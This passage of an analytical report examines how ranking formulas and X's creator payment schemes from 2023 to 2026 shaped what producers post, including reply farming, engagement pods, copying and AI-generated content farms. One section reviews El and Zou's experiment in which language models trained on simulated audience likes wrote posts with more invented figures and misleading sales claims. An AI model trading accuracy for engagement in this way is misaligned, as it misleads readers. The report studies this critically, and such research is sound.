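The calculation gives most weight to users who gained thousands of engagements and probably cared little about each one. The 8.4-second estimate comes from a model that calculates an effect for each kind of user and counts every user equally, so it better describes a typical person. But multiplying it by 455 would give over an hour of extra time, about ten times what the boosted users actually spent.

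The experiment measured how active people were on Twitter, but not what kind of tweets they wrote. If someone writes 2% more tweets of the same sort as before, the inventory gets larger but no worse. The boost also gave people little reason to change their style, because it applied equally to everything they posted. Mummalaneni and colleagues cite two other studies that did examine content. Reddit users who received an award then made posts similar to the ones that had won, while users of an image-sharing site moved away from what had earned them recognition.

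The result also doesn't show what would happen if Twitter boosted everyone. The boost worked because it applied to only about 0.8% of Twitter's active users. Multiplying every score by 16 would leave the order of the tweets unchanged, so nobody would gain attention.

### Why ordinary A/B tests miss producers

Platforms usually test a new formula on a random group of users, which works well for measuring effects on readers. For example, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) assigned X users to one of the platform's two feeds for seven weeks in 2023 and found that turning on the ranked feed shifted their political attitudes. But both groups in such an experiment read posts by the same producers, who can't write a separate version for each group.

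Suppose that a columnist gains 1,000 readers every time she insults someone, and that a new formula would make her lose 500 instead. The platform tries the new formula on 1% of its users. During the test, each insult brings her:

$$0.99\times 1{,}000-0.01\times 500=985 \text{ readers}$$

So she has almost as much reason to insult people as before, no matter how long the test lasts. Once the platform gives everyone the new formula, each insult loses her 500 readers and she will probably stop. The test would have underestimated the benefit of the change, just as a test of a formula that rewards insults would have underestimated the harm. If she did change her style during the test, both groups would see the change, so comparing them would not reveal it.

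User tests therefore couldn't have warned Facebook that parties would respond to its 2018 formula with more attacks. Milli and colleagues make a similar point about experiments on Facebook and Instagram, in which changing the ranking did not significantly affect how people felt about their political opponents. The experiments could not detect any effect the algorithms had by changing what people post.

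### Tests that change the rule for producers

To measure how producers respond to a ranking formula, a platform has to rank the content of two groups of producers with different formulas. *Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems* (2023) explains that this is difficult because each reader sees a single list with content from both groups, so the platform has to merge two rankings into one. Moving one group's items up pushes the other group's down, so the comparison group no longer shows what would have happened without the test. The paper proposes principles for merging the rankings to limit this problem.

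Another solution is to change the feeds of the people connected to a producer. *Feedback Shaping* (2021) describes an experiment in which a platform selected creators and changed the ranking for their connections, but not for the creators themselves. The new ranking accounted for how much feedback encourages each creator to continue. A simple version raised the number of creators who stayed active by 5.26%.

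This design avoids the columnist's problem because nearly everyone who might see a creator's posts has a feed ranked by the new formula. It suits someone with a few hundred connections, but a national newspaper has readers in almost every group, so the platform could not give it its own formula without changing the feed for most users.

*Creator-Side Recommender System* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes how Kwai, a short-video app with over 100 million users, finds viewers whose responses will encourage a creator. Kwai has tried dividing its creators into groups along with its users. If each group of users sees only its own group of creators, the app in effect runs two separate platforms side by side. But everyone then has less content to choose from, which could itself affect the results.

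The Kwai engineers also note that creators on the app can see likes and comments but not how long people watch. Creators can respond only to what they see or can work out, so YouTube's creators, who get detailed reports on where viewers leave, have a much better chance of adapting to a ranking formula that rewards watch time.

Platforms could also randomise whole markets, for example by using one formula for ten languages and another for ten others. Most newspapers and parties write in one language, so nearly all of their audience would see posts ranked by the same formula, and after six months researchers could compare what newspapers and parties posted under each formula. But with only twenty languages, a couple of elections or scandals could easily hide the effect.

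A more basic gap is that these experiments have mostly measured activity, not quality. *Feedback Shaping* counts creators who stayed, and *Long-run User Value Optimization in Recommender Systems through Content Creation Modeling* (2022) gives randomly chosen producers a larger audience to learn which will produce more. Platforms have a commercial interest in how much content people make, but they also need to know about its quality, because a formula that leads people to post more could also lead them to post worse content.

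### How the two pressures compare

The evidence suggests that the ranker changes feeds faster than producers do. The difference Milli and colleagues measured appears as soon as someone opens the app, and X apparently removed most rage bait from people's feeds within weeks. The producers in Brady and colleagues' data changed by only 2–3% from one day to the next, even when their feedback doubled.

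How much producers eventually change depends on whether such small increases accumulate. If someone's outrage rose by 2.5% a day and each increase lasted, it would be 50% higher after about 17 days. If each increase faded by the next day, it would never be more than 2.5% higher. The weaker response among experienced users suggests that the increase levels off, but doesn't show at what level.

Ordinary users are also a poor guide to how producers with staff and income at stake behave. The American newspapers that Shen studied made their Facebook posts less slanted within weeks of an announcement in 2022. That is much faster than any change in the Twitter data, although the change was in slant rather than outrage, and the newspapers had been told that the rule was changing.

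The ranker's immediate effect is well established, at least on Twitter, and there is good evidence that producers respond to what gets rewarded. But the studies can't show which does more harm in the end, because they measure the two effects in different units and over different periods. A platform could find out by extending the *Feedback Shaping* design. For several months, it would rank the feeds of each creator's connections with one of two formulas, one of which counts replies for much less. It would then show new readers posts from both groups of creators in random order and ask which had been worth their time. Since the readers would see the posts unranked, any difference in their answers would come from the producers.

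## Paying for engagement on X, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023, X began paying some users for their posts. Until then, a high rank had brought most of them only attention, which they had to turn into money elsewhere. Payment rewards the measure itself, which Manheim and Garrabrant compare to offering a bounty on dead cobras. X has since made several changes to what it pays for, so its programme shows how people on a single site respond as the formula changes.

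### Advertisements in replies, 2023

Under its first formula, X paid creators a share of the revenue from ads in the replies to their posts. According to X's help page *Ads Revenue Sharing*, only views by verified users counted, which mostly meant paying subscribers. Creators had to subscribe too, and needed 500 followers and 5 million views in three months. TechSpot's *X (formerly Twitter) releases long-awaited ad revenue* reported that people in 115 countries could take part.

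A long reply thread had room for more advertisements, so the payment formula gave people a financial reason to start arguments. When X lowered the entry threshold in 2023, Social Media Today warned that the programme could fill the site with low-quality posts. The publication added that creators had to appeal to subscribers in particular, which encouraged them to write about Tesla, politics or vaccines.

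Replying to other people's popular posts took even less effort. A reply under a post that millions of people read will get views even if it adds nothing and its author has no followers. Uehara and Murayama (2026), in *Impression Zombies*, studied such accounts in Japan, where users had given them that name. In July 2024 they collected 9,909 replies to 101 Japanese posts that had each received more than 50,000 likes within a day. Four people judged whether each reply was irrelevant to the post and sounded machine-made, and they attributed 4,360 replies (44%) to impression zombies.

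These accounts averaged about 43 posts a day, compared with 14 for the other accounts. Those less than 500 days old averaged 87. The entry threshold of five million views in 90 days helps explain why they posted so much. It works out to about 55,600 views a day, so an account that posts 14 times a day needs almost 4,000 views per post. At 43 posts a day it needs about 1,300, and at 87 only about 640.

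Impression zombies also posted fake requests for rescue after an earthquake struck Ishikawa on 1 January 2024, less than six months after the programme began.

The 44% covers only the most popular Japanese posts, where farming paid best, and no equivalent count exists from before July 2023. Uehara and Murayama also couldn't see who was being paid. They treated a verification mark as one sign of a zombie account, so the marks can't be independent evidence of a financial motive. Account age is better evidence, but fairly weak. About 25% of the zombie accounts were less than 500 days old, roughly the age of the programme, compared with 18% of the others. Most of the zombie accounts therefore existed before X paid anyone, and their owners may have changed how they used them.

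X's early response addressed accuracy rather than replies. In October 2023 its owner, Elon Musk, announced that posts corrected through Community Notes, the site's system for users to add context, would earn nothing. He wanted to "maximize the incentive for accuracy over sensationalism", according to AFP (2024). But someone who posts dozens of times a day loses little when one post stops earning, and a nonsensical reply may contain no claim to correct.

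### Engagement from subscribers, 2024

In October 2024, X announced that it would stop basing payments on advertisements. Social Media Today reported that from 8 November X would instead pay for engagement from X Premium subscribers, with up to 25% of subscription income going to creators. Engagement from people on more expensive plans would count for more, and X said it would pay only for "genuine interactions".

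The cheapest way to get engagement from subscribers is to subscribe and trade engagement with other subscribers. If 50 subscribers each post four times a day and reply to all of one another's posts, each writes 196 replies a day, which takes about 16 minutes at five seconds per reply. Each also receives 196 replies a day, or 5,880 in a 30-day month.

X did not publish its calculation, so this estimate of the group's earnings assumes that X divides a fixed pot in proportion to engagement. Social Media Today guessed that the pot was $4 million a month, based on two million subscribers paying $8 each. If subscribers produce 400 million genuine interactions a month, each interaction is worth one cent, and a member of the group earns about $59 a month for an $8 subscription.

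Because the pot is fixed, the money comes from other creators. If a thousand such groups form, they add 294 million interactions, and the value of each interaction falls to about 0.58 cents. Members still make about $34, while a creator who doesn't take part loses 42% of her income. Gaming the pot therefore costs the platform little directly, which may give it less reason to act quickly.

People were already cooperating in this way before the new formula took effect. The BBC's *How X users can earn thousands from US election misinformation* found networks of dozens of accounts that shared one another's posts several times a day and coordinated in group chats. The posts mixed true material with false claims and AI-generated images. One man said he spent up to 16 hours a day on X and made in the "low thousands" of dollars a month. A woman who sometimes posted or shared more than 100 messages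 a day estimated that she made a couple of hundred. The BBC checked such figures against the accounts' views and followers and found them credible. Some members wanted to help a candidate win as well as make money.

### Views in the home feed, January 2026

On 16 January 2026, X announced that it would pay for views by Premium subscribers in the home feed, and that replies would no longer earn anything. According to PPC Land (2026), Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, said that "about half of reply spam" had come from people who used groups on the messaging app Telegram to game the programme. Unlike a spam filter, the change stopped their replies from earning money without requiring X to decide which replies were genuine.

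X took 30 months to stop paying for replies, while impression zombies were exploiting disasters within six months. The delay shows that producers can get far ahead of a platform that leaves a bad incentive in place. It doesn't show that platforms are inherently slow to react, because X could have used its ranking formula to hide the replies at any time. There seem to be no public figures on how much reply spam remained after January. Repeating Uehara and Murayama's count would be a simple way to find out.

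The new formula also tied payments more closely to ranking. X's algorithm largely determines which posts appear in the home feed, so whatever it overvalued now earned money as well as attention. X no longer paid for replies, but the ranking code it published in August still gave a predicted reply ten times the weight of a predicted like. A creator could therefore provoke replies, rise in the feed and get paid for the extra views.

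X also more than doubled the amount it shared with creators, which increased the reward for gaming the system too. It said it might give more weight to Articles, its format for long posts, and offered $1 million for the best Article of at least 1,000 words by an American user. Judges would rely mainly on the same home-feed views. One user suggested giving $10,000 to each of the top 100 instead, which would have given more writers a realistic chance.

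How strictly X applied the formula is unclear. PPC Land reported that payments would depend only on home-feed views, but X's help page *Creator Revenue Sharing* said that these views "carry weight" alongside the type of subscriber and the format of the post.

### Copied posts and "BREAKING", April 2026

Once X based payments on views in the home feed, copying became the easiest way to earn money. Anyone can download a popular video and post it again in under a minute, while filming a new one may take days and the video may still not become popular. Accounts that mainly copy are called aggregators. Some are useful because they find things their followers would have missed, but the formula paid them as if they had made the material.

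In April 2026 Bier announced that X would try to identify who first wrote a post and give them part of the money. X had also cut all aggregators' payments to 60% of what they had been and would cut them by another 20% in the next payment cycle, according to Social Media Today. An aggregator who used to make $1,000 would get $600, and then $480 if the 20% is taken from the reduced payment or $400 if it is taken from the original one. Bier planned a permanent deduction for people who put "BREAKING" on every post. He said copied posts and clickbait had crowded out real creators and slowed the growth of new ones.

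These are cases of demonetisation rather than demotion, in keeping with Bier's promise that X would "never infringe on speech or reach". A 40% cut is unlikely to stop someone whose posts cost almost nothing to make, because $600 for a few hours of copying is still good pay. Giving the money to the original author is a stronger measure because it removes the copier's gain and makes original work more profitable. However, X first has to recognise the copy.

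X had used payment rules in a similar way in March, after AI-generated videos of the war in Iran spread across social media. People who posted such footage without labelling it would lose payments for 90 days, and would lose them permanently if they did it again. Bier said it had become trivial to make misleading content with AI, according to 404 Media's *X Will Stop Paying People for Sharing Unlabeled AI-Generated War Footage*.

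Bier also proposed removing the financial incentive to post about other countries' politics, but Musk stopped the plan after several of his favourite users complained. The episode shows a limit on what a platform's staff can do about gaming, since the accounts that earn the most from a payout formula may also have the most influence with the person who decides whether to change it.

### The feed without its highest earners, June 2026

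In June 2026, X ran a test on 3% of traffic in which it removed the 30 accounts it paid the most from the feed. The company said that both time spent on X and the number of daily users rose in the test.

This is odd for a feed that ranks posts by predicted engagement. If posts from the 30 accounts regularly reached the top, X's models had predicted more engagement for them than for the posts that replaced them. Removing those accounts' posts should have reduced engagement, or at best left it unchanged.

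One possible explanation is that a post can do well by its own numbers and still make people leave. In this invented example, an infuriating post holds the average reader for 30 seconds and an ordinary one for 20. The infuriating post also makes 3% of readers close the app when they would otherwise have stayed for another ten minutes. Its effect on total time is:

$$30-0.03\times 600=12 \text{ seconds}$$

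People spend ten seconds longer on the infuriating post than on the ordinary one, but their whole visit is eight seconds shorter. People who leave annoyed may also be less likely to come back the next day, which would explain the rise in daily users. X's ranking formula adds up predicted actions on each post, so it could easily leave out these losses.

If this explanation is right, gaming had reduced the engagement X was trying to increase, and any value its users got. X was also paying the most to accounts that its feed did better without. The result fits the theorem by Immorlica and colleagues that ranking by engagement can lower engagement, but doesn't confirm it. The theorem concerns what creators choose to make, and the 30 accounts had little reason to write differently during a test on 3% of traffic.

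The test is also weaker evidence than it appears. X published no data with its statement, so outsiders can't check how large the increases were or how long they lasted. High earnings also don't prove that an account was gaming the system. People may have been tired of seeing the same 30 names, in which case removing 30 excellent writers might have had the same effect. X could have checked this by separately removing 30 accounts that got as many views but didn't rely on bait.

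Even if all 30 were gaming the system, they were a tiny and unusual group who had become top earners under a formula that X has since replaced. They are weak evidence about the thousands of smaller accounts that earned a few hundred dollars. Still, the statement was awkward for X because it implied that the company had been spending its money badly, which makes it somewhat more believable than a claim that a new feature had succeeded.

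### Enforcement in July 2026

The next rule targeted open requests for engagement. On 16 July, Bier announced that X would remove from the payment programme anyone who solicited engagement three or more times, and would consider suspending their account. His example was "I’ll follow everyone who replies". *X updates its engagement bait detection* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X was using its AI system Grok to find such posts, and that Bier said Grok had become better at it.

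Facebook had demoted similar posts since 2017, and both companies' rules miss posts that provoke replies without asking for them. X's rule was probably still worthwhile. Offers to follow everyone who replies are easy to post in large numbers and add nothing to a feed, so X could remove them with little risk of losing anything good.

Bier also described how X would treat copies altered to avoid detection. If someone added a watermark or an introduction to another person's video, the original uploader would get credit for the paid views. The same applied to popular text posts. The most commonly copied one was a remark that Twitter is like the smoking section of the internet. The added watermarks and introductions suggest that copiers had responded to duplicate detection, although people also add watermarks for other reasons.

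X said it had removed nearly 4,000 accounts in the July enforcement, and Bier reported that it had detected 1.5 million stolen posts in that payment cycle. X pays every two weeks, so that is more than 100,000 a day. Copying was still common after X had cut aggregators' payments, but without earlier figures it is unclear whether the cuts had reduced it.

Some creators complained that the penalties were arbitrary. X gave no error rate, but even if only 1% of the posts it flagged as stolen were flagged wrongly, that would be 15,000 mistakes in two weeks. Short jokes are especially difficult to judge because two people can think of the same one. Creators also couldn't tell whether a fall in their income came from a penalty, since X published its ranking weights in August but not the weights it used for payments.

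### A creator's income from provocation

*One of X's most notorious ragebaiters explains how the outrage business earned* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the incentives from a creator's side. Robby Lefkowitz started an anonymous account called Murray Hill Guy in June 2024, while bored at his job with a protein company. By September 2026, X had paid him just under $80,000. He said he stood by about 80% of his posts and that the rest were meant to provoke people.

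His most successful post, in the summer of 2025, was a screenshot in which a woman called off a date after the man wouldn't say how he had voted. It got more than 50 million views and brought him about half of his followers. His next two-week payment was "in the thousands". Even if he received $9,000, all of it for that post, X paid only about 18 cents per thousand views. YouTube creators reportedly made $3 to $5 per thousand views from each advertisement. One reason for the difference is that X paid only for subscribers' engagement.

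Lefkowitz has since posted mostly about dating. He often shares a recording of a woman's dating profile and asks his followers to comment on her appearance. He said he typically earned $3,000 to $10,000 a month from X for two to three hours of work a day. At 75 hours a month, that is about $40 to $133 an hour. His total averages only about $3,000 a month since he began, so the better months must have come later, once he had a large following.

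Hostile responses paid as well as friendly ones. Users who mocked Lefkowitz's posts spread them to more people, and he told Roytburg that "any engagement is good". He also admitted that he had made up a dating story and attached a stranger's photograph to it. An invented story takes less time to produce than a true one, and the author can add whatever details will anger readers most.

Lefkowitz also earned money from coaching and advertisers, including $1,500 for a single post, so he would have had reasons to provoke people even if X had paid nothing. He and other creators told Roytburg that the programme had helped change what appeared on the site, though it had not created the urge to post. Some of the others made good money with less controversy. Lefkowitz's case shows that provocation could pay well, but it doesn't show that most creators chose it.

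### The original-content programme, September 2026

Bier left in early August 2026, about a year after he joined (Bell, 2026, *X's head of product is leaving the company one year after joining*). Two days later X announced that it would close the revenue-sharing programme, which it now called "misaligned". It ended on 7 September, and a new programme opened the next day. Allegra Jacchia, who leads creator products at X's parent company SpaceXAI, said the aim was to reward new ideas and to "focus on quality over quantity" (Mercante, 2026, *X creates a new revenue model for creators*).

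What X pays for has changed less than these statements suggest. X's rules, *Original Content Rewards Program*, define a qualified view as one by a Premium subscriber in the home feed, with at least half of the post visible. X counts each subscriber only once per post. Apart from these details, X had been paying for the same thing since January.

The larger changes concern who can join and which posts count. Creators now have to apply, and X reviews each application. They need 500,000 home-feed views from verified users in 90 days, excluding views of replies. This may be harder to meet than the old requirement of 5 million views. For example, if verified users account for 5% of a creator's views, the creator needs 10 million views in total to get 500,000 from verified users. Because views of replies don't count, creators can't qualify by posting thousands of replies to other people's posts.

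X no longer pays for compilations or copied posts, including copies with only slight changes, such as a filter or a different speed. It also does not pay for misleading posts, automated posts or posts that only advise others on how to earn more from X. Someone who repeatedly asks for likes or replies can lose access to the programme. Other platforms have introduced similar rules on originality, mainly in response to AI-made content.

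These rules make copying less profitable, but they don't remove the reward for outrage, because a cruel remark about a stranger can be original. X approved Lefkowitz on the first day and, he said, had never contacted him about breaking a rule, although he regularly asked people to comment. X may treat asking for opinions on a subject differently from simply asking for replies, in which case a creator can avoid the rule by asking a question.

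X also counts commentary on other people's material as original if it adds a "genuine perspective". This is sensible, because much of what people value on the site is commentary. But X must then decide how much an aggregator has to add to a copied video, and an AI model can write a sentence of opinion in a second. Platforms started with measures like view counts partly because they don't require this judgement.

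The way X counts views has another loophole. A subscriber who reads one long post gives its author one qualified view, but can give five if the author splits it into five short posts. Unless X gives long posts at least five times the weight, the formula still favours quantity.

The rules let X punish anything that undermines the purpose of the programme, "even if such conduct is not specifically listed". That makes gaming riskier, but it also leaves honest creators less certain about what X will punish. If X rejects an application, the creator can appeal once, and can apply again after 90 days.

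There seem to be no public figures on whether posts have improved since September. Repeating the June test with the 30 highest earners under the new rules would help. If removing them reduced the time people spent on X, the company would at least be paying accounts that keep people there.

### A bonus for posting videos

X's next payment programme, the Video Kickstart Bonus, pays invited creators who post 15 original vertical videos, each under three minutes long, on 15 different days within about a month. Hutchinson (2026) reported it on 1 November in *X launches new bonus program for video creators*. Creators who join also get faster entry to the original-content programme, which Hutchinson describes as a share of advertising income, although X's rules base it on qualified views.

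The easiest way for creators to earn the bonus is to post 15 very short clips, or 15 old ones they have already posted elsewhere, which X allows. The bonus rewards quantity, though Jacchia had promised less than three months earlier to focus on quality. It does not depend on how many people watch or reply, so a creator who wants only the bonus has no reason to make videos that infuriate people.

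## AI-made content and the rules on originality, 2022 to 2026

Copying a popular post takes less than a minute, but a platform can compare the copy with the original, as X did in 2026. Generative AI (models that produce text, images or video on request) lets producers post material that takes almost as little effort to make and matches nothing already online.

A content farm such as Demand Media used to spend about $20 on an article, so it had to predict which articles would be profitable. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the cost of producing another item has fallen close to zero, first for text and images and then for video. A farm can now post many variants, see which ones rank and make more like them, without having to predict what will succeed.

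### Posting everything and keeping what ranks

If one video in 1,000 goes viral and earns $5,000 while the rest earn nothing, the average video earns $5. A producer who spends $200 per video loses $195 on each, on average, but one who spends $1 makes $4 and has a good reason to post thousands.

Making more videos also lets an AI farm find one that performs further above its average. If engagement per video follows a bell curve, the best of five will on average be about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. If all 1,000 are equally worthless, the best one gets more engagement only through luck or a better trick. Upworthy usually tested four or five headlines on its own visitors, whereas an AI farm tests its videos on the platform, where the 999 failures take up space in other people's feeds.

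The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *How Spammers, Scammers and Creators Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook* describes how spammers made striking images instantly and very cheaply, then made more of whatever won engagement.

Many people call the results "AI slop". According to *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026), the term has come to mean low-effort, mass-produced and derivative AI content that saturates social media feeds. One example is a 60-second video about a ginger cat who saves up for a ring and then loses his partner to a rich white cat. The ginger cat has human fingers, but the video still has 186.5 million views.

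Complaints about slop can help its makers. NPR (2025) interviewed a creator called Garilao, whose AI videos had nearly 500 million views. Comments accusing him of making slop used to bother him, but he now gives them a heart and thanks the commenters for their engagement.

AI can also help people who don't run content farms. *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity* (2026) compares LinkedIn posts by the same authors and finds that the ones they wrote or edited with AI got more comments and reactions. It also follows 44,936 authors over time and finds that those who increased their use of AI posted more often, wrote longer posts and got more engagement per post. AI may not have caused all of the gain, since these authors may have started taking LinkedIn more seriously at the same time, but the results still give authors a reason to use it.

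### How much AI-made content there is

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) provide the best measurement of AI-generated text on the web in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages that Common Crawl, a public web archive, had saved between January 2019 and August 2026. They corrected for detection errors, using pages from before 2022 to estimate how often human writing was mistaken for AI writing, and texts of known origin to estimate how often AI writing was missed. They found that AI had written or edited text on about 24% of pages by August 2026. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

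Much of this AI text probably has nothing to do with gaming rankings. The figure includes, for example, a hairdresser who uses a chatbot to edit her website. The sites with the fewest important links belong largely to small businesses, local organisations and individuals. AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages in that group, compared with 11.6% in the best-connected group.

*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) comes closer to counting farms because it looks for whole sites whose informational text is mostly machine-written with little human input. It judges each site from 15 pages, and in tests it wrongly flagged 0.12% of human-written sites. It classified 20.9% of the sites that Common Crawl archived between January and July 2026 as mostly machine-written.

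In 2025 they also searched Bing for 10,000 how-to questions, the kind eHow once specialised in answering. Of the sites in the results that they could classify, 13.6% were mostly machine-written, and 43.8% of the searches returned at least one such site in the top ten. Bing ranked these sites only slightly lower than others, at a median position of 12 compared with 11.

The largest content farm with a single owner has 18 sites and more than 290,000 posts, and one advertising account collects the income. Each site covers a narrow subject, such as eggs, and credits every article to one fictitious author with an AI-generated portrait. At Demand Media's cost of $20 an article, the posts would have cost $5.8 million. AI has also made link farms, an older tactic, cheaper. One group of 32 sites carries no advertisements, and its pages link to sites that pay a Russian network to boost their search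 rankings.

He and Govindan regard their figures as a lower bound, and newer models are making detection harder. In September 2026 they made 67 sites with the latest version of a commercial AI website builder, and their method flagged none of them. A commercial detector flagged all 67, but checking 100,000 sites with it would cost over $100,000, which may well be more than it costs to generate the text.

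For video, *Measured from the feed* (2026) adds up the counts that AI video services publish and gets a total of about 6.2 billion videos a year, or 17 million a day. Grok Imagine accounts for about 3.8 billion of them. The total counts generated videos, many of which may never have reached a platform.

The video-editing company Kapwing tested what platforms show new users. Net Influencer reports that 104 of the first 500 Shorts (YouTube's short vertical videos) shown to a new account, or 21%, were AI-generated. *Nearly 60% of TikTok videos shown to new users are AI slop* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kapwing examined 10,742 TikTok videos in 2026 and found that 59% were AI-generated junk. TikTok may be worse than YouTube, but AI video also became more common between the two studies.

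These figures come from new accounts with no viewing history, so they don't show what the average user sees. Feeds depend heavily on what a person has watched before, so *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) studies search results instead. In June 2025 the research group AI Forensics found AI-generated content in about 25% of the top results for common hashtags on Instagram and TikTok, according to *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026).

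Kapwing also looked at the 100 top trending YouTube channels in each country and found hundreds that posted almost nothing but AI videos. SlashGear's *Study Shows Nearly A Quarter Of YouTube Videos Fed To New Accounts* puts their combined income at an estimated $117 million a year. According to The Decoder, the ten highest earners together make an estimated $33.6 million a year, and many slop producers live in countries such as India, Kenya and Ukraine, where YouTube can pay more than the median wage. The figures don't support SlashGear's conclusion that YouTube shows new users slop intentionally, because a system that recommends whatever people are likely to watch could produce the same feed without anyone at YouTube intending it.

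In *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook*, DiResta and Goldstein (2024) studied 125 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI images. The pages had a median of 81,000 followers. One post with an AI image was among Facebook's 20 most viewed in the third quarter of 2023, with 40 million views. Facebook also showed the images to people who didn't follow the pages. 404 Media reported that some of the spam linked to AI-generated sites full of advertisements. Because the researchers picked pages that used AI heavily, their study can't show how much of Facebook's content was AI-made.

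### El and Zou's experiment

A content farm that keeps the material that ranks well learns from its audience by trial and error. A language model can learn from that audience more directly if someone trains it on the audience's choices. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how this kind of training affects accuracy.

The researchers used two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. For the social media part of the experiment, each model was given a news article and instructed to write posts that would get as many likes as possible while staying faithful to the facts. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of 20 characters, including Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. Each character saw two posts, gave its thoughts and chose the one it would like.

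El and Zou then trained the writing models in two ways. In the simpler one, the model learned to imitate the posts that most of the audience preferred. In the other, called text feedback, it also learned to predict what the characters had said about the posts. After training on 1,024 articles, the models wrote posts about another 1,024, and the audience compared these with posts by the untrained versions.

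A win rate of 50% would mean that training had made no difference, so El and Zou report the excess over 50%. They also used GPT-4o to check posts for disinformation. The table gives the results for text feedback with this audience and with a second one, whose members were described only by age, sex, education, income and type of home area.

| Model and audience | Excess win rate (points) | Disinformation before | Disinformation after |
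|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, characters | 7.51 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Llama, characters | 2.43 | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Qwen, demographic profiles | 5.70 | 2.70% | 4.79% |
| Llama, demographic profiles | 5.83 | 5.86% | 5.66% |

The paper's summary gives only the first row, a 7.5% increase in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. Those figures are correct for Qwen, but Llama also became more popular and its disinformation fell by 28.9%. Qwen's percentage increase is large partly because its starting rate was very low. In a sample of 1,024 posts, its number of disinformation posts would rise from about 17 to 49, while Llama's would fall from about 80 to 57. Across both models, disinformation rose from 4.72% to 5.16% of posts, a relative increase of 9%.

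Both models ended up at around 5%. Possibly the audience liked a certain amount of specific detail, and training moved Llama down towards it and Qwen up. Chance also plays a part. The untrained Llama scored 7.78% in one set of runs and 5.86% in the other, a gap of 1.92 points, so its fall of 2.25 points after training isn't much larger. Qwen's rise is harder to attribute to chance because it appeared with both audiences, but its disinformation fell slightly with the simpler training method and the second audience.

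"Disinformation" is also a strong word here, because GPT-4o counted any number or quantitative claim that did not appear in the source article. In El and Zou's example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the trained model wrote 80. This method would count true figures from other sources and miss false claims that contain no numbers.

The same experiment covered advertisements and election speeches. With the first audience, misleading sales claims and populist language became more common in both models under both training methods. Both also rose on average with the second audience, so these findings are more robust than the one about social media. El and Zou tested the sales result with people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). They didn't do this for social media posts, and real users might notice and punish a wrong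 number when GPT-4o mini would not.

The experiment therefore shows that training on engagement can make posts less accurate, not that it always does. In Qwen, an instruction to stay faithful to the facts was not enough to prevent this. How fast producers can respond to a ranking depends partly on training time, which was one to two hours per run on a single processor. A real farm would also have to wait for its posts to collect likes before it had anything to train on.

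### Rules against mass production

Platforms mostly treat AI content like any other upload. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) finds that eight of them, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, state that their existing rules apply to it. This makes sense, since plenty of good videos contain AI material. It also means platforms have to define what is wrong with slop without just saying that AI made it.

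Google responded in March 2024 with a search rule against "scaled content abuse". The rule prohibits making many pages mainly to manipulate rankings rather than to help users, whether people or software write them. Google's older rule had focused on automatically generated text, which was becoming hard to recognise. The new rule doesn't require Google to recognise such text, but it depends on the publisher's purpose, which a search engine can't observe. For example, a plumber who publishes 30 AI-written guides to blocked drains wants to rank well but may also help people.

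Google also banned buying lapsed web addresses to exploit their old reputation. The researchers He and Govindan found apparent examples in Bing's results. In one, the address of a defunct nonprofit, the Center for Governmental Studies, now hosts generic articles on subjects from weather to tattoos.

Google said in April 2024 that its changes that spring had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%. The figure depends on Google's own definition of low quality. He and Govindan searched Bing a year later, so their results can't confirm or refute it.

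YouTube acted through its payment rules. In July 2025 it renamed its rule on "repetitious" content to "inauthentic" content and clarified that it covered mass-produced videos. Channels that break the rule can't earn advertising income, but their videos can stay up. YouTube called the change a minor update, because such videos had never qualified for payment. It still allows AI-generated videos that follow its rules, McClure (2026) reported that August in *YouTube explains its AI slop policy*.

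Demonetisation should work better against an AI farm than against most producers, because a farm has little reason to post except money. But it doesn't affect farms that earn money elsewhere, such as the Facebook pages that sent people to their own websites.

In January 2026 YouTube went further and terminated 16 channels, according to *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026). Together they had 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views, or about 290 million views each on average, so they had plenty of time to earn money before YouTube removed them. Sixteen channels is also a small number compared with the hundreds of AI channels that Kapwing had counted.

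New farms were still appearing in August 2026, when *AI “news” channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom* (Stan, 2026) described AI-generated channels that drew large audiences with invented stories about the collapse of Democratic-run states. That same month, *YouTubers worry that a new policy will lead to more AI slop* (Mendez, 2026) reported that creators feared a change in how YouTube counts views would bring in more slop.

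### Viewer surveys and creators without faces

YouTube has also begun asking viewers to rate on a five-point scale how much a video seems like AI slop. Producers can't choose who answers, as with YouTube's satisfaction surveys. But people are poor judges of what AI has made. Comments on the Facebook images suggested that many users thought they were real, particularly pictures of ordinary things such as houses and children's art. The survey may therefore miss convincing AI videos and flag human-made ones that look generic.

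Some human creators say YouTube's campaign has already hurt them. They run "faceless" channels, which show pictures or footage with a voice-over and never show the creator. Such channels existed for years before AI video. Constantin reports that YouTube's algorithm now favours hosts who appear on camera and penalises faceless creators whose work is entirely human-made.

The creators' complaint is plausible, although Constantin's article gives their side and a channel can lose views for many reasons. Many AI farms are faceless too, so a system that learns to recognise slop from examples could easily learn to treat any video without a host as slop. The mistake would hurt honest creators more than farms, because a farm can open another channel the same day, while somebody who has spent five years building a history channel can't replace it. A face is also a weak sign of human work now that AI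 can generate a presenter.

Creators also wonder whether Google will use the survey answers to train its own video models. If it did, a model trained on ratings meant to identify slop could learn to make videos that viewers don't recognise as slop, much as El and Zou's models learned from their audience's comments.

### Rules on originality

Meta's main rule concerns copying. In July 2025 it announced that it would temporarily cut off payments to Facebook accounts that repeatedly reuse other people's videos, photos or text, and would reduce the reach of everything those accounts post. It said it had taken action against about 500,000 accounts for spam or fake engagement in the first half of that year.

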